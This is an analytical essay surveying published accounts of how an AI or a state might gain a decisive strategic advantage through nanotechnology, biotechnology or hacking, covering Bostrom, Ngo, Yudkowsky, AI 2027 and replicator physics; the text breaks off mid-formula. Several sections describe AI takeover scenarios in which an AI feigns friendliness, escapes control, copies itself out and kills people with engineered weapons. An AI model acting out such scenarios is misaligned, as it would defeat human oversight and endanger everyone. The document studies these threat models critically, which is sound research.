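# Nanotechnology, biotechnology and hacking as hypothetical routes to a decisive strategic advantage

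## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why are these three technologies named?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals, in technology or other resources, that would let its holder take control of the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is used in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence. Most writers imagine the holder as an AI system far more capable than any human, or as the company or government that runs it. Some of them have tried to explain how software in a data centre could take control of the planet, and their explanations tend to involve nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), biotechnology or hacking. Hacking is an everyday crime and biotechnology is a large industry, but the explanations require forms of both well beyond what people can do now, and a nanotechnology that nobody has built.

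Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tentatively defines a superintelligence as any thinking system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify because it is good only at chess. Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it has conscious experience. He also allows for narrower cases, such as an "engineering superintelligence" that vastly outperforms the best human engineers, and he imagines a specialised AI that could invent molecular machines from a loose description of what the user wants. He is unsure whether such a specialist could exist. Engineering also involves working out what the user meant, coping with unexpected faults and obtaining materials, so the skill may be inseparable from general intelligence.

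The takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. In Bostrom's scheme it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and tools of a developed country, and it ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. (Not everyone uses the words this way. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, thinks that today's language models point to a climb of months to years, and calls that slow.)

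Bostrom then asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The winner could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Before his book, Bostrom (2005) had written in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. In that earlier paper, Bostrom already thought a singleton could plausibly result if a single agency gained a decisive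 lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology.

An actor can have the advantage and never use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

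### An advantage over whom, and when

Whether a technology is decisive depends on the period and on its owner's rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom writes that an agent's power to shape the future depends on how its capabilities compare with those of other agents whose goals conflict with its own. If there are no such agents, the absolute level of its capabilities matters little once it passes a certain threshold, because the agent can take its time developing whatever it lacks.

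One question in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, was how productive a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a ten-thousandfold rise in productivity would still leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader thought this bar too high, since a team that could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere would not need to out-produce the whole economy. Both points seem right. Out-producing the world is a very demanding way to dominate it, and a new weapon might let a small actor dominate without doing so.

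Readers in the same discussion also debated whether the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are a historical example. In each case, a few hundred men defeated a state of millions, helped greatly by smallpox and other diseases and by large numbers of local rebels. One reader answered that an AI could find human allies too. Bostrom's definition covers "other advantages" as well as technological ones, so disease and allies can count, but their role makes the conquests weak evidence about what technology alone can do.

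Controlling the world is usually harder than destroying it. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. An actor can threaten destruction without that security. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala therefore introduced a second term, the major strategic advantage, for "technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. Anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal already has such an advantage, because they could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence.

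Sotala uses the second term, "major strategic advantage", because an AI might act before it is ready to win. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Because either could move first, each has reason to strike when its overall odds are best, even if those odds are slim. Such a strike might kill hundreds of millions of people and leave nobody in control. The difference between the two kinds of advantage is easy to overlook when discussing pathogens or cyberattacks. Evidence that an attack could kill ten million people is evidence of a major strategic advantage, but it doesn't establish whether the attacker would control anything afterwards.

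### What Ngo claimed

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named nanotechnology, biotechnology and hacking together in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a long report on the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. He was dissatisfied with existing arguments and wanted to make the most compelling case he could. He spends only a few lines on the three technologies, but those lines contain three claims that need separate treatment.

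Writers have described a single AI seizing power through superhuman nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. Ngo argues that such accounts are hard to make detailed because the technologies do not exist yet, though a story can also lack detail because the thing it describes would not work. Ngo also claims that some future technology would very probably give a decisive strategic advantage to an actor who was alone in having it. Ngo concludes that the plausibility of these scenarios depends on whether AI will develop rapidly enough for so much power to concentrate in one place.

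The existence claim does not depend on any particular technology. If molecular machinery were proved impossible, the accounts that rely on it would fail, but the claim could still be true. Sotala argues for this kind of structure in general. He thinks critics are right to object that a single detailed scenario piles up burdensome details, whereas a claim of the form "A or B or C could happen" can still hold if one part fails. At least one part must still have a real chance of happening, because three nearly impossible routes have only a small combined chance. Nobody can refute the existence claim by examining examples, which makes it easier to defend but less informative.

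Ngo's conclusion also does not follow from the existence claim alone. Physics may permit a technology that an early superintelligence could not build for decades because it lacked the necessary experiments, materials or factories. Fast progress in AI gives one actor a lead in thinking, but that lead becomes decisive only if the actor can turn it into a working technology before rivals catch up. How long that takes depends at least as much on chemistry, biology and computer security as on AI.

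In naming these three technologies, Ngo was reporting what earlier writers had described, and Bostrom's book shows part of the reasoning behind their choice. Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks at which an AI could excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. Hacking is one of the six, while biotechnology and nanotechnology appear as examples of what technology research might yield, with "powerful military force" among the possible results.

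All three also suit an actor that starts out as software with few physical resources. Pimpale notes that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium to start with, while a biological weapon requires a laboratory and a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Bostrom notes that a biological or nanotechnological weapon that copies itself could begin from a microscopic stock. Hacking doesn't multiply anything physical, but it can give the attacker control of machines, money and weapons that other people already have. An AI that had to start with steelworks and shipyards would need the cooperation of a large part of the economy, and for much longer.

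### One AI or many

Ngo sorts the most compelling disaster scenarios into two families. In the first, which he takes from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, a single AI gains power mainly through technological breakthroughs and largely apart from the wider economy. In the second, for which he cites Christiano, many AIs gain influence inside existing economic and political systems as companies and institutions hand over more and more of their decisions. In these scenarios, no single AI seizes the world, and no superweapon is necessary. Sotala describes a case of this second kind, called "the gradual takeover", in which people know the arrangement is risky but keep it because it is profitable and has become hard to undo.

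Only the single-AI scenarios rely on nanotechnology, biotechnology and hacking, and not all of them do. In another of Sotala's scenarios, a single AI gains a decisive advantage mostly through ordinary business. A corporation follows the AI's strategic advice, grows too powerful for society to stop, and dominates the world while the AI's code quietly sabotages other AI projects.

The speed of the takeoff separates the families because it affects how many projects compete. Bostrom reasons that if the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible. In the discussion that Grace hosted, Christiano agreed that very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised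 the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them if different resources suddenly became valuable. He thought such a change was not very likely, and without one he saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional.

A reader can reject every story about superweapons and still accept most of Ngo's argument. The philosopher William MacAskill told Ngo that it was highly controversial to expect a fast transition to one AI with more power than all the others combined. Ngo replied in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* that he was defending the weaker claim that AI systems will eventually drive history, and will probably take it somewhere people do not want. He did not want this claim to depend on a takeoff of less than a month. He considered a takeoff of less than a decade fairly plausible, and did not expect the difference between a month and a decade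 to affect his arguments much.

### A working test

Pimpale defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop its own. This test is easier to apply to a particular technology than the standard of "complete world domination". He reasons that an actor who can freeze everyone else's progress and keep advancing will eventually dominate, whatever the initial state of the world.

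The test is more lenient than Bostrom's definition because an AI that could sabotage every rival laboratory indefinitely would pass it, even if it governed no territory. It is also stricter because it considers whether an actor would use an advantage, which Bostrom deliberately treats as a separate question from who has one. Pimpale argues that an option an actor would never take, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. He gives the example of President Eisenhower, who ruled out a preventive nuclear war because of how many people it would kill.

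Pimpale's addition seems sensible for governments but is less helpful for an AI, because nobody knows in advance what an AI would be willing to do, and Bostrom gives reasons to think that it might hold back less than people do. States do not usually risk all their territory for a small chance of gaining much more, but an AI's goals might favour that gamble. Human conspirators also have to fear one another, while an AI that acts as one agent has no partners to fear. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on, which gives everyone a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

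Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which work only while they stay secret. Nuclear weapons are public, and their owner can often get its way by threat alone. A drone swarm that an AI laboratory hides from its own government is covert. Pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm, since their owner can benefit from them only by using them. Many hacking tools would be covert, because a defender who learns of a software flaw can repair it. A self-copying weapon might be either, depending on whether other actors could prepare a defence once they knew about it.

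### Who the single actor might be

The single actor in these scenarios could be an AI system, the company that built it, a state, or a small group with access. Bostrom thinks a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the system itself would hold the more immediate power and might use it against its makers as well as everyone else. Pimpale also asks what people could do if they controlled the system only briefly, such as a rogue employee with a few hours or military coup plotters with a few days.

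Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on who has it. Pimpale's example is a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a select few who are immune. A terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democratic government would not, so by his test the same pathogen could be decisive for the group and useless to the government. The actor's size also matters. Grace remarked that the United States, already a large fraction of the world, might plausibly have dominated the rest of it with the atomic bomb, but that any small group involved would have found this hard. Pimpale thinks public capabilities usually belong to states for a similar reason. A company or lone group with a superweapon would still be on some government's territory, so it would have to keep the weapon secret until the day it used it.

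The technology can also change how willing a government is to use its advantage. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. He observes that a first strike would then be much more tempting. Governments that would never release a plague could take a bloodless route like this, perhaps through hacking or very precise machines. Enforcing a treaty might be another route. Pimpale counts a joint international AI project with strong punishments for defecting countries as a decisive strategic advantage, held jointly by its leading states.

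## What have the published accounts described?

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, collected the many ways writers have imagined AI causing a catastrophe and argued that different kinds dominate at different levels of AI ability. In most stories where nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking leads to world domination, one AI is so capable that it, or a state that controls it, can invent things nobody else can. Some writers expect the technology they describe, while others offer it only as an example.

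### Yudkowsky's one-week route

Yudkowsky (2006) gave one of the earliest detailed accounts, in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which was published in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was answering the objection that software, however fast it thinks, can affect the world only as fast as people carry out its orders. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and he argued that physics would permit a brain a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He reasoned that its first project would be to find the shortest way to get manipulators that work at a similar speed.

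In Yudkowsky's example, the AI learns enough about how proteins fold to design new ones for particular jobs. It emails orders to commercial laboratories, then pays someone to mix what they deliver or tricks someone into doing it. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology that can copy itself. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding.

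Long before Yudkowsky, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that people who could design proteins could go on to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He later analysed manipulators that would make more than a million movements per second. Yudkowsky added an AI that could complete the whole development in days without a laboratory of its own.

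He leaves a good deal blank. He does not say which proteins the AI would design, how the crude machine would build its successor, or how many generations of machine would come between the beaker and the finished technology. He also allows no time for failure. A week leaves room for very few rounds of ordering and delivery, so the first designs would have to work almost immediately. (The million-fold speed is an assumption too. Physics may permit it, but the first superintelligence might be much slower.)

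In Yudkowsky's account, nanotechnology would give an AI what he called "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. The AI could then rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goals without needing robot armies or blackmail, and people would die because it had other uses for their atoms. A friendly AI with the same machinery could do enormous good. He thought curing cancer was too small an example, because such an AI could make cells programmable and so deal with disease in general.

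He did not claim that an AI would take this particular route. He wrote that it was only one he had thought of, and that a mind with some 19,000 years of thinking time in that one week might find a better one, perhaps by combining existing technologies that nobody had thought to combine. He compared the task to breaking into a computer by chaining several weak flaws together, where an attacker who finds one path blocked tries another. He also acknowledged the problem of burdensome details, noting that people often find a story more believable when it has more of them.

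Yudkowsky distinguished three ways of imagining a superhuman AI: as a human genius, as a civilisation from the future, or as a different species whose abilities look like magic to us, as a gun would to a wolf. He thought the species comparison was probably the closest but admitted that a writer cannot build a detailed story from it. He therefore based his nanotechnology route on the future-civilisation comparison, using an invention that humans might reach in a century or so rather than one they could not understand.

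He advised AI designers to assume that the AI will have absolute power. He argued that if an AI would hurt people when given magic, its design is wrong whether or not magic exists. This is a safety margin like the one engineers add to a bridge, and a designer can accept it without believing in any of the technologies.

### Bostrom's four phases

In Bostrom's book of 2014 the takeover has more structure and less chemistry. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from the reading group in which Grace led the earlier discussion, gives the phases in order:

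1. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and acquires whatever important abilities it still lacks.
3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be well disposed, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset so that they cannot oppose it.

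Bostrom lists six abilities, which he calls superpowers, that an AI could use at different points. It could use hacking to steal hardware and money and to escape, social manipulation to win support, and technology research to produce weapons or surveillance. An ability qualifies as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This very high threshold assumes much of the outcome, because an AI that is better at weapons research than everybody else combined is already close to a decisive strategic advantage.

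For the final phase, Bostrom imagines a self-replicating biological or nanotechnological weapon that the AI spreads thinly around the world in advance and then sets off everywhere at once. He adds that a machine with superhuman research ability could probably devise something more effective. He also considers an AI that takes over by manipulating politics and markets or by hacking into existing weapons, though he suspects this would be needlessly slow. He does not explain how the AI would develop or test its own weapon, and he gives no fixed length for the secret phase.

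In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology people can foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing, as well as others "of which we are as yet clueless".

Bostrom's overall argument depends little on the particular weapon. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's central reasoning and drew only one premise from this chapter, that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. Like Ngo's existence claim, this premise does not specify a technology. But somebody who doubts that an AI would have the physical means will want at least one example that works.

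*Superintelligence 8* quotes one such doubter, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, from his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, bigger but not in charge. His point is fair but limited, since intelligence may bring power only under certain conditions, and the stories about technology are attempts to describe those conditions.

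The discussion under the summary also helps explain why writers turn to weapons. One reader worried about an AI that collected a large share of the world's wealth by trading shares. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets rather than allow that. People can refuse to honour an AI's financial wealth, but an AI with its own factories or weapons would not need their agreement.

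### Everybody at once

Yudkowsky told a shorter and deadlier version of his story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. An AI with internet access again orders proteins, persuades an unwitting person to mix them, and gets a small first factory that can build better machines. This time the product is a bacterium-sized machine of diamond-like material that runs on sunlight and copies itself from elements in the air. The machines spread through the atmosphere and into people's bodies, then kill everybody at a set time.

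Yudkowsky doesn't say how long the whole plan would take, and he covers the step from the first factory to the finished machine in one sentence. He does point to progress on an earlier step, protein folding. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve it, and he notes that they ask this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein structures. That seems a good answer to their objection, but it supports the plan only as far as the first protein, because designing a factory out of new proteins is a different and larger problem than predicting the shape of one.

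He calls the story his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He chose nanotechnology because other people had already analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve, and he thinks even the minimum they identified would be enough. He claims more generally that a capable enough AI with a moderately good connection to the outside world could gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. Elsewhere in the list he mentions an AI that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and another that gets what it wants by manipulating people.

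AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that an AI could make humanity lose a conflict without winning it. If everyone died tomorrow, the group argued, the AI would probably be doomed as well. The objection is strong against an AI that has only a pathogen or a cyberweapon, because people run the power stations and chip factories it needs. It is weaker against the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, in which the AI has self-copying machinery before it strikes. That machinery would have to replace an industrial economy as well as kill people, and Yudkowsky says much more about how it would kill people than about how it would replace the economy.

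### Two stories from 2025

In two accounts from 2025, the AI needs people for longer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and improve very quickly during 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the company and the American government keep deploying a system they have reason to distrust, because they fear a Chinese competitor. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a common successor, while robots take over more and more of industry. In 2030 the successor, which no longer needs humans, kills nearly all of them with engineered biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

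The weapon takes up only a few lines of a long story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not explain how the AI designs it, and they arguably have less need to, because the AI already has a robot economy and the trust of both governments by the time it acts. In their other ending, the company slows down and builds an AI that it can control, and a small committee of executives and officials, rather than the AI, ends up with extraordinary power.

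Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tell the story of an AI called Sable. It copies itself out of the company that trained it, gets money and human helpers over the internet, and works in secret. It still needs people, so it does not try to kill them all. It releases an engineered disease that makes the survivors depend on AI for treatment, and they give Sable more computers and robots. It becomes a full superintelligence with its own molecular machinery only later.

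Yudkowsky's three versions differ in what the AI needs at the start. The AI of 2006 needs a working molecular machine within days. Sable starts with hacking and persuasion, moves on to biotechnology, and reaches nanotechnology last, relying on human industry for most of that time. This sequence answers the objection about power stations, but it also gives people more chances to notice something and intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares say that real events would differ from their story, and that they are confident only about how it would end.

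### States with superweapons

In another group of accounts, the AI stays under control and a government uses it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine: the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everybody else. They set it beside an extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect similar technology but think that nobody will be able to control the AI that invents it. (Supporters of their remaining doctrine expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without producing any weapon that lets one actor prevail over all the others.)

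Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a prominent version of the dominance view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he predicted superhuman hacking and billions of drones. He thought a lead of only months might be decisive, because progress could be fast enough to take AI from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. He wrote that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. He did not expect nuclear weapons to protect them, because better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

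Aschenbrenner's weapons are mostly larger or better versions of things that armies already have, which makes them easier to believe in than self-copying machines. But building them would take an enormous industrial effort, which other governments would probably notice before the weapons were ready. The nanotechnology stories avoid this problem because the work in them starts on a small scale, in a beaker.

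*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides possible superweapons by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A weapon that gives "subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most other ways, though their nuclear deterrent would still work. Examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and advanced drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and could leave every rival subject to one state's will.

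To get a strategic monopoly, a state would have to remove its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list technologies that might contribute, but give no designs or dates for them. In a "transparent ocean", nuclear submarines could no longer hide. AI might also find every mobile missile launcher on land, or confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. A defensive system might shoot down any remaining missiles.

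Of the three technologies that Ngo named, nanotechnology does not appear by name in this list, and biological weapons appear in a separate discussion of terrorism. Hendrycks and colleagues include cyberweapons but place them in the lesser category, which would give sweeping advantages but not cancel a nuclear deterrent. By contrast, the weapons that Amadori and colleagues attribute to the dominance doctrine include cyberwarfare that might completely disable an opponent's ability to retaliate.

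Hendrycks and colleagues finish their list with "unknown unknowns", superweapons that nobody can foresee today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, along with technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. Listing unknown weapons is not evidence that they exist, since nobody can examine them. But leaving them out would imply that we already know every important weapon, which would be a strange assumption. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

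### The pivotal act

Some writers want a friendly actor to use the same kind of technology first, to carry out what discussions of AI risk call a pivotal act. This is a single large action that permanently improves humanity's position, usually by stopping anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that the first people to have an AI that does what they intend will have to use it for an act of this kind. He thinks they would otherwise gain very little, because he expects that within two years five other actors will be able to destroy the world.

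Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Nanomachines would have to find them wherever they were. He says he does not advocate this and uses the example only to give a rough idea of how much power a pivotal act would take, calling it a mild overestimate. *AGI Ruin* thus presents the airborne machines as the least that a hostile superintelligence could do, and burning the GPUs as slightly more than a protector would need to do.

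Yudkowsky also denies that any weak and safe AI could perform a pivotal act. He reasons that if people could nearly manage the act by themselves, they would not need to wait for AI, and that their opponents are about as capable as they are. In his view, an AI that can do what no human can do against determined opposition is inherently dangerous, and could kill everybody if its makers got its goals wrong.

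A group that could burn every GPU would nearly pass Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage, whatever its intentions. Other governments would have to trust those intentions, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they would. They expect states to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country a monopoly of power, and they argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

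If they are right about how easy sabotage is, governments could hold back dangerous projects for a while without any nanotechnology. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the projects will not stay easy to find. He expects the computing power needed for dangerous AI to keep falling, so that ever weaker actors can build it, and he thinks that restraint among the leading powers only delays this. How long sabotage could work therefore depends largely on how long dangerous AI will require large, visible data centres.

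Aschenbrenner describes a gentler use of the same advantage. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting rules against the spread of superintelligence. This plan doesn't require destroying anything, but the offer works only because the other side knows what would happen if it refused.

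### Prediction, illustration or lower bound

An author may include a technology in a story like these as a prediction, an illustration or a lower bound. A prediction means the author expects something close to it to happen. An illustration shows the kind of thing the author has in mind. A lower bound means the author is claiming that a superintelligence could do at least this much, because the technology would work and a smarter mind would use it or find something better.

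| Account | Who acts | Technology and its use | Time | What the author leaves blank | Offered as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | An AI | Protein design leading to nanotechnology, to rearrange matter | About a week after solving protein folding | How each machine builds the next | Illustration, used partly as a lower bound |
| Bostrom, 2014 | An AI | Self-copying biological or nanotechnological weapon, to remove opposition | Not fixed | How the AI develops and tests the weapon | Illustration |
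| *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | An AI | Nanotechnology, to kill everyone | No total; the deaths come at one moment | The path from first factory to finished machine | Lower bound |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A state | Hacking, drones and missile defence, to defeat rival militaries | A lead of months, with rivals outclassed within years | Designs of the weapons | Prediction about kinds of weapon |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | An AI, or a small committee | Robots and biological weapons, to replace and kill people | About three years from 2027 | How the AI designs the pathogens | Best guess, with wide uncertainty |
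| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A state | Cyberweapons, submarine detection, missile defence and unknown weapons, to subdue rivals | None given | How any of them would work | Illustration |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | An AI | Hacking, then a disease, then nanotechnology, to gain resources and control | No firm timetable | The design of the disease and the machines | Illustration |

The accounts that come closest to prediction rely on things that partly exist, such as drones, robots, missile defences and pathogens. Authors who describe more exotic technology generally do not expect that exact technology to appear. They are confident about the outcome but treat the means as replaceable. Yudkowsky is the clearest case. He has told the story three times, with a different sequence of events each time and the same result.

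Predictions, illustrations and lower bounds should be judged differently. A prediction is weak if the events it describes are unlikely, even if they are possible. An illustration can still hold if its details are wrong, provided that something else of the same kind would work. A lower bound relies on the idea that a superintelligence's best plan would be at least as good as a plan a human has written down. The likelihood of that exact plan being used hardly matters, but the technology in it has to be feasible, because the argument only works if the human plan would succeed.

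Critics and defenders of the nanotechnology stories can easily talk past each other. A critic who says an AI is unlikely to order proteins by email has not answered *AGI Ruin*, because Yudkowsky never said it was likely. But a defender cannot dismiss a technical objection to the machines by saying they are only an example, because Yudkowsky rests his lower bound on analyses that he takes to show what nanotechnology could physically achieve. If those analyses are wrong, he needs a different plan that works. Saying that a superintelligence would surely think of one assumes the conclusion he set out to support.

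## Could nanotechnology do what the accounts ask of it?

Drexler did most of the engineering analysis behind Yudkowsky's lower bound, and he made two different proposals. In the 1980s he described microscopic machines that copy themselves, and from the 1990s he described factories small enough to sit on a desk. The airborne machines in *AGI Ruin* belong with the first proposal. Several standard objections are much stronger against the first proposal than against the second.

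### From assemblers to factories

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random and react wherever their structure makes a reaction likely. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that the machine's position determines where the bond forms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces one of his proposed steps for laying down carbon. A tool inserts a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece, twists 90 degrees to break one bond, then pulls away to break the last bond holding the carbon to the tool.

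An assembler would follow instructions to carry out long sequences of such steps. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the design from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). A box supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, and conveyors bring the arm molecules for fuel and building material. Behind the box, a device reads a tape (a long molecule with bumps that encode the instructions) and triggers the arm's movements and tool changes. These parts total about a million atoms. A system that could copy itself would also need more arms, chemical processors and a simple computer, bringing the total to under 150 million atoms. Drexler assumed a billion, to be safe. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and a system working at that rate would place a billion atoms in about 17 minutes, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

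*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes factories based on the same chemistry. In the exchange that Baum introduced, Drexler wrote that these factories would contain no living cells and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Tiny devices would join molecules into small parts, bigger devices would join those into larger parts, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that if each machine put together a thousand pieces, it would take only ten stages to get from molecules to a finished car. Such a factory could build another factory, so its owner's capacity would still multiply. But it would need suitable chemicals and power, and it could not escape and live off plants.

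Nanotechnology would appeal to anyone who wants to dominate the world mainly because of its speed. Drexler reasons that if moving parts shrink by a factor of a million, they can move a million times as often, and a factory's output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. The owner would also need few suppliers, since common chemicals could replace much of what an industrial economy trades in. The owner could also make weapons that nobody else could. Drexler told his critic that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

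In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann divide nanotechnology into four levels, starting with ordinary chemical synthesis and biotechnology. They expect the more substantial dangers only at the fourth level, fast manufacturing with atomic precision, which they place decades in the future. They argue that an attacker at that level could do everything a biological attacker could, and more.

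### What thirty-six doublings amount to

Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If only the original replicator made copies, one per period, there would be 36 copies at the end. If every copy also copies itself, the population doubles in each period and reaches 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736.

A billion atoms, mostly carbon, weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would weigh less than two milligrams. But at the same growth rate, it would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as all the carbon in living things after about 29 hours. Nearly all the growth comes at the end, so a limit on growth that has no effect for most of a day can still determine the outcome.

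Drexler himself warned in 1986 that omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger that became known as gray goo. Robert Freitas, an enthusiast for the technology who was then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first attempt to work out its limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). His initial estimate was even faster than Drexler's. He calculated that a minimal replicator might need only 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself, and that with unlimited supplies it would convert the biosphere in about two hours. He thought a copying time of one second was probably out of reach, because faster-moving arms run hotter and make more mistakes.

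The replicators would also have to spread, and at an average wind speed of ten metres a second they would need nearly a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. An attacker who prepared a million evenly spaced starting points could cut this to about 40 minutes.

Raw materials are a more awkward problem, because biomass is rich in carbon but poor in some other elements that Drexler's designs use. Sulphur makes up 4% to 8% of the designs that Freitas examined but only 0.2% of the human body, so a replicator short of sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. A different design might need less sulphur, but the energy requirement is harder to design around. Using Drexler's figures, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would consume about 100 megajoules. Wood contains about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so a replicator fuelled by wood would have to burn more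 than five kilograms of it for each kilogram of machinery it built.

Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas used the standard law for radiation from a warm surface to find the shortest time in which the final doubling could happen without exceeding a chosen temperature:

t = E / (kT⁴ − S)

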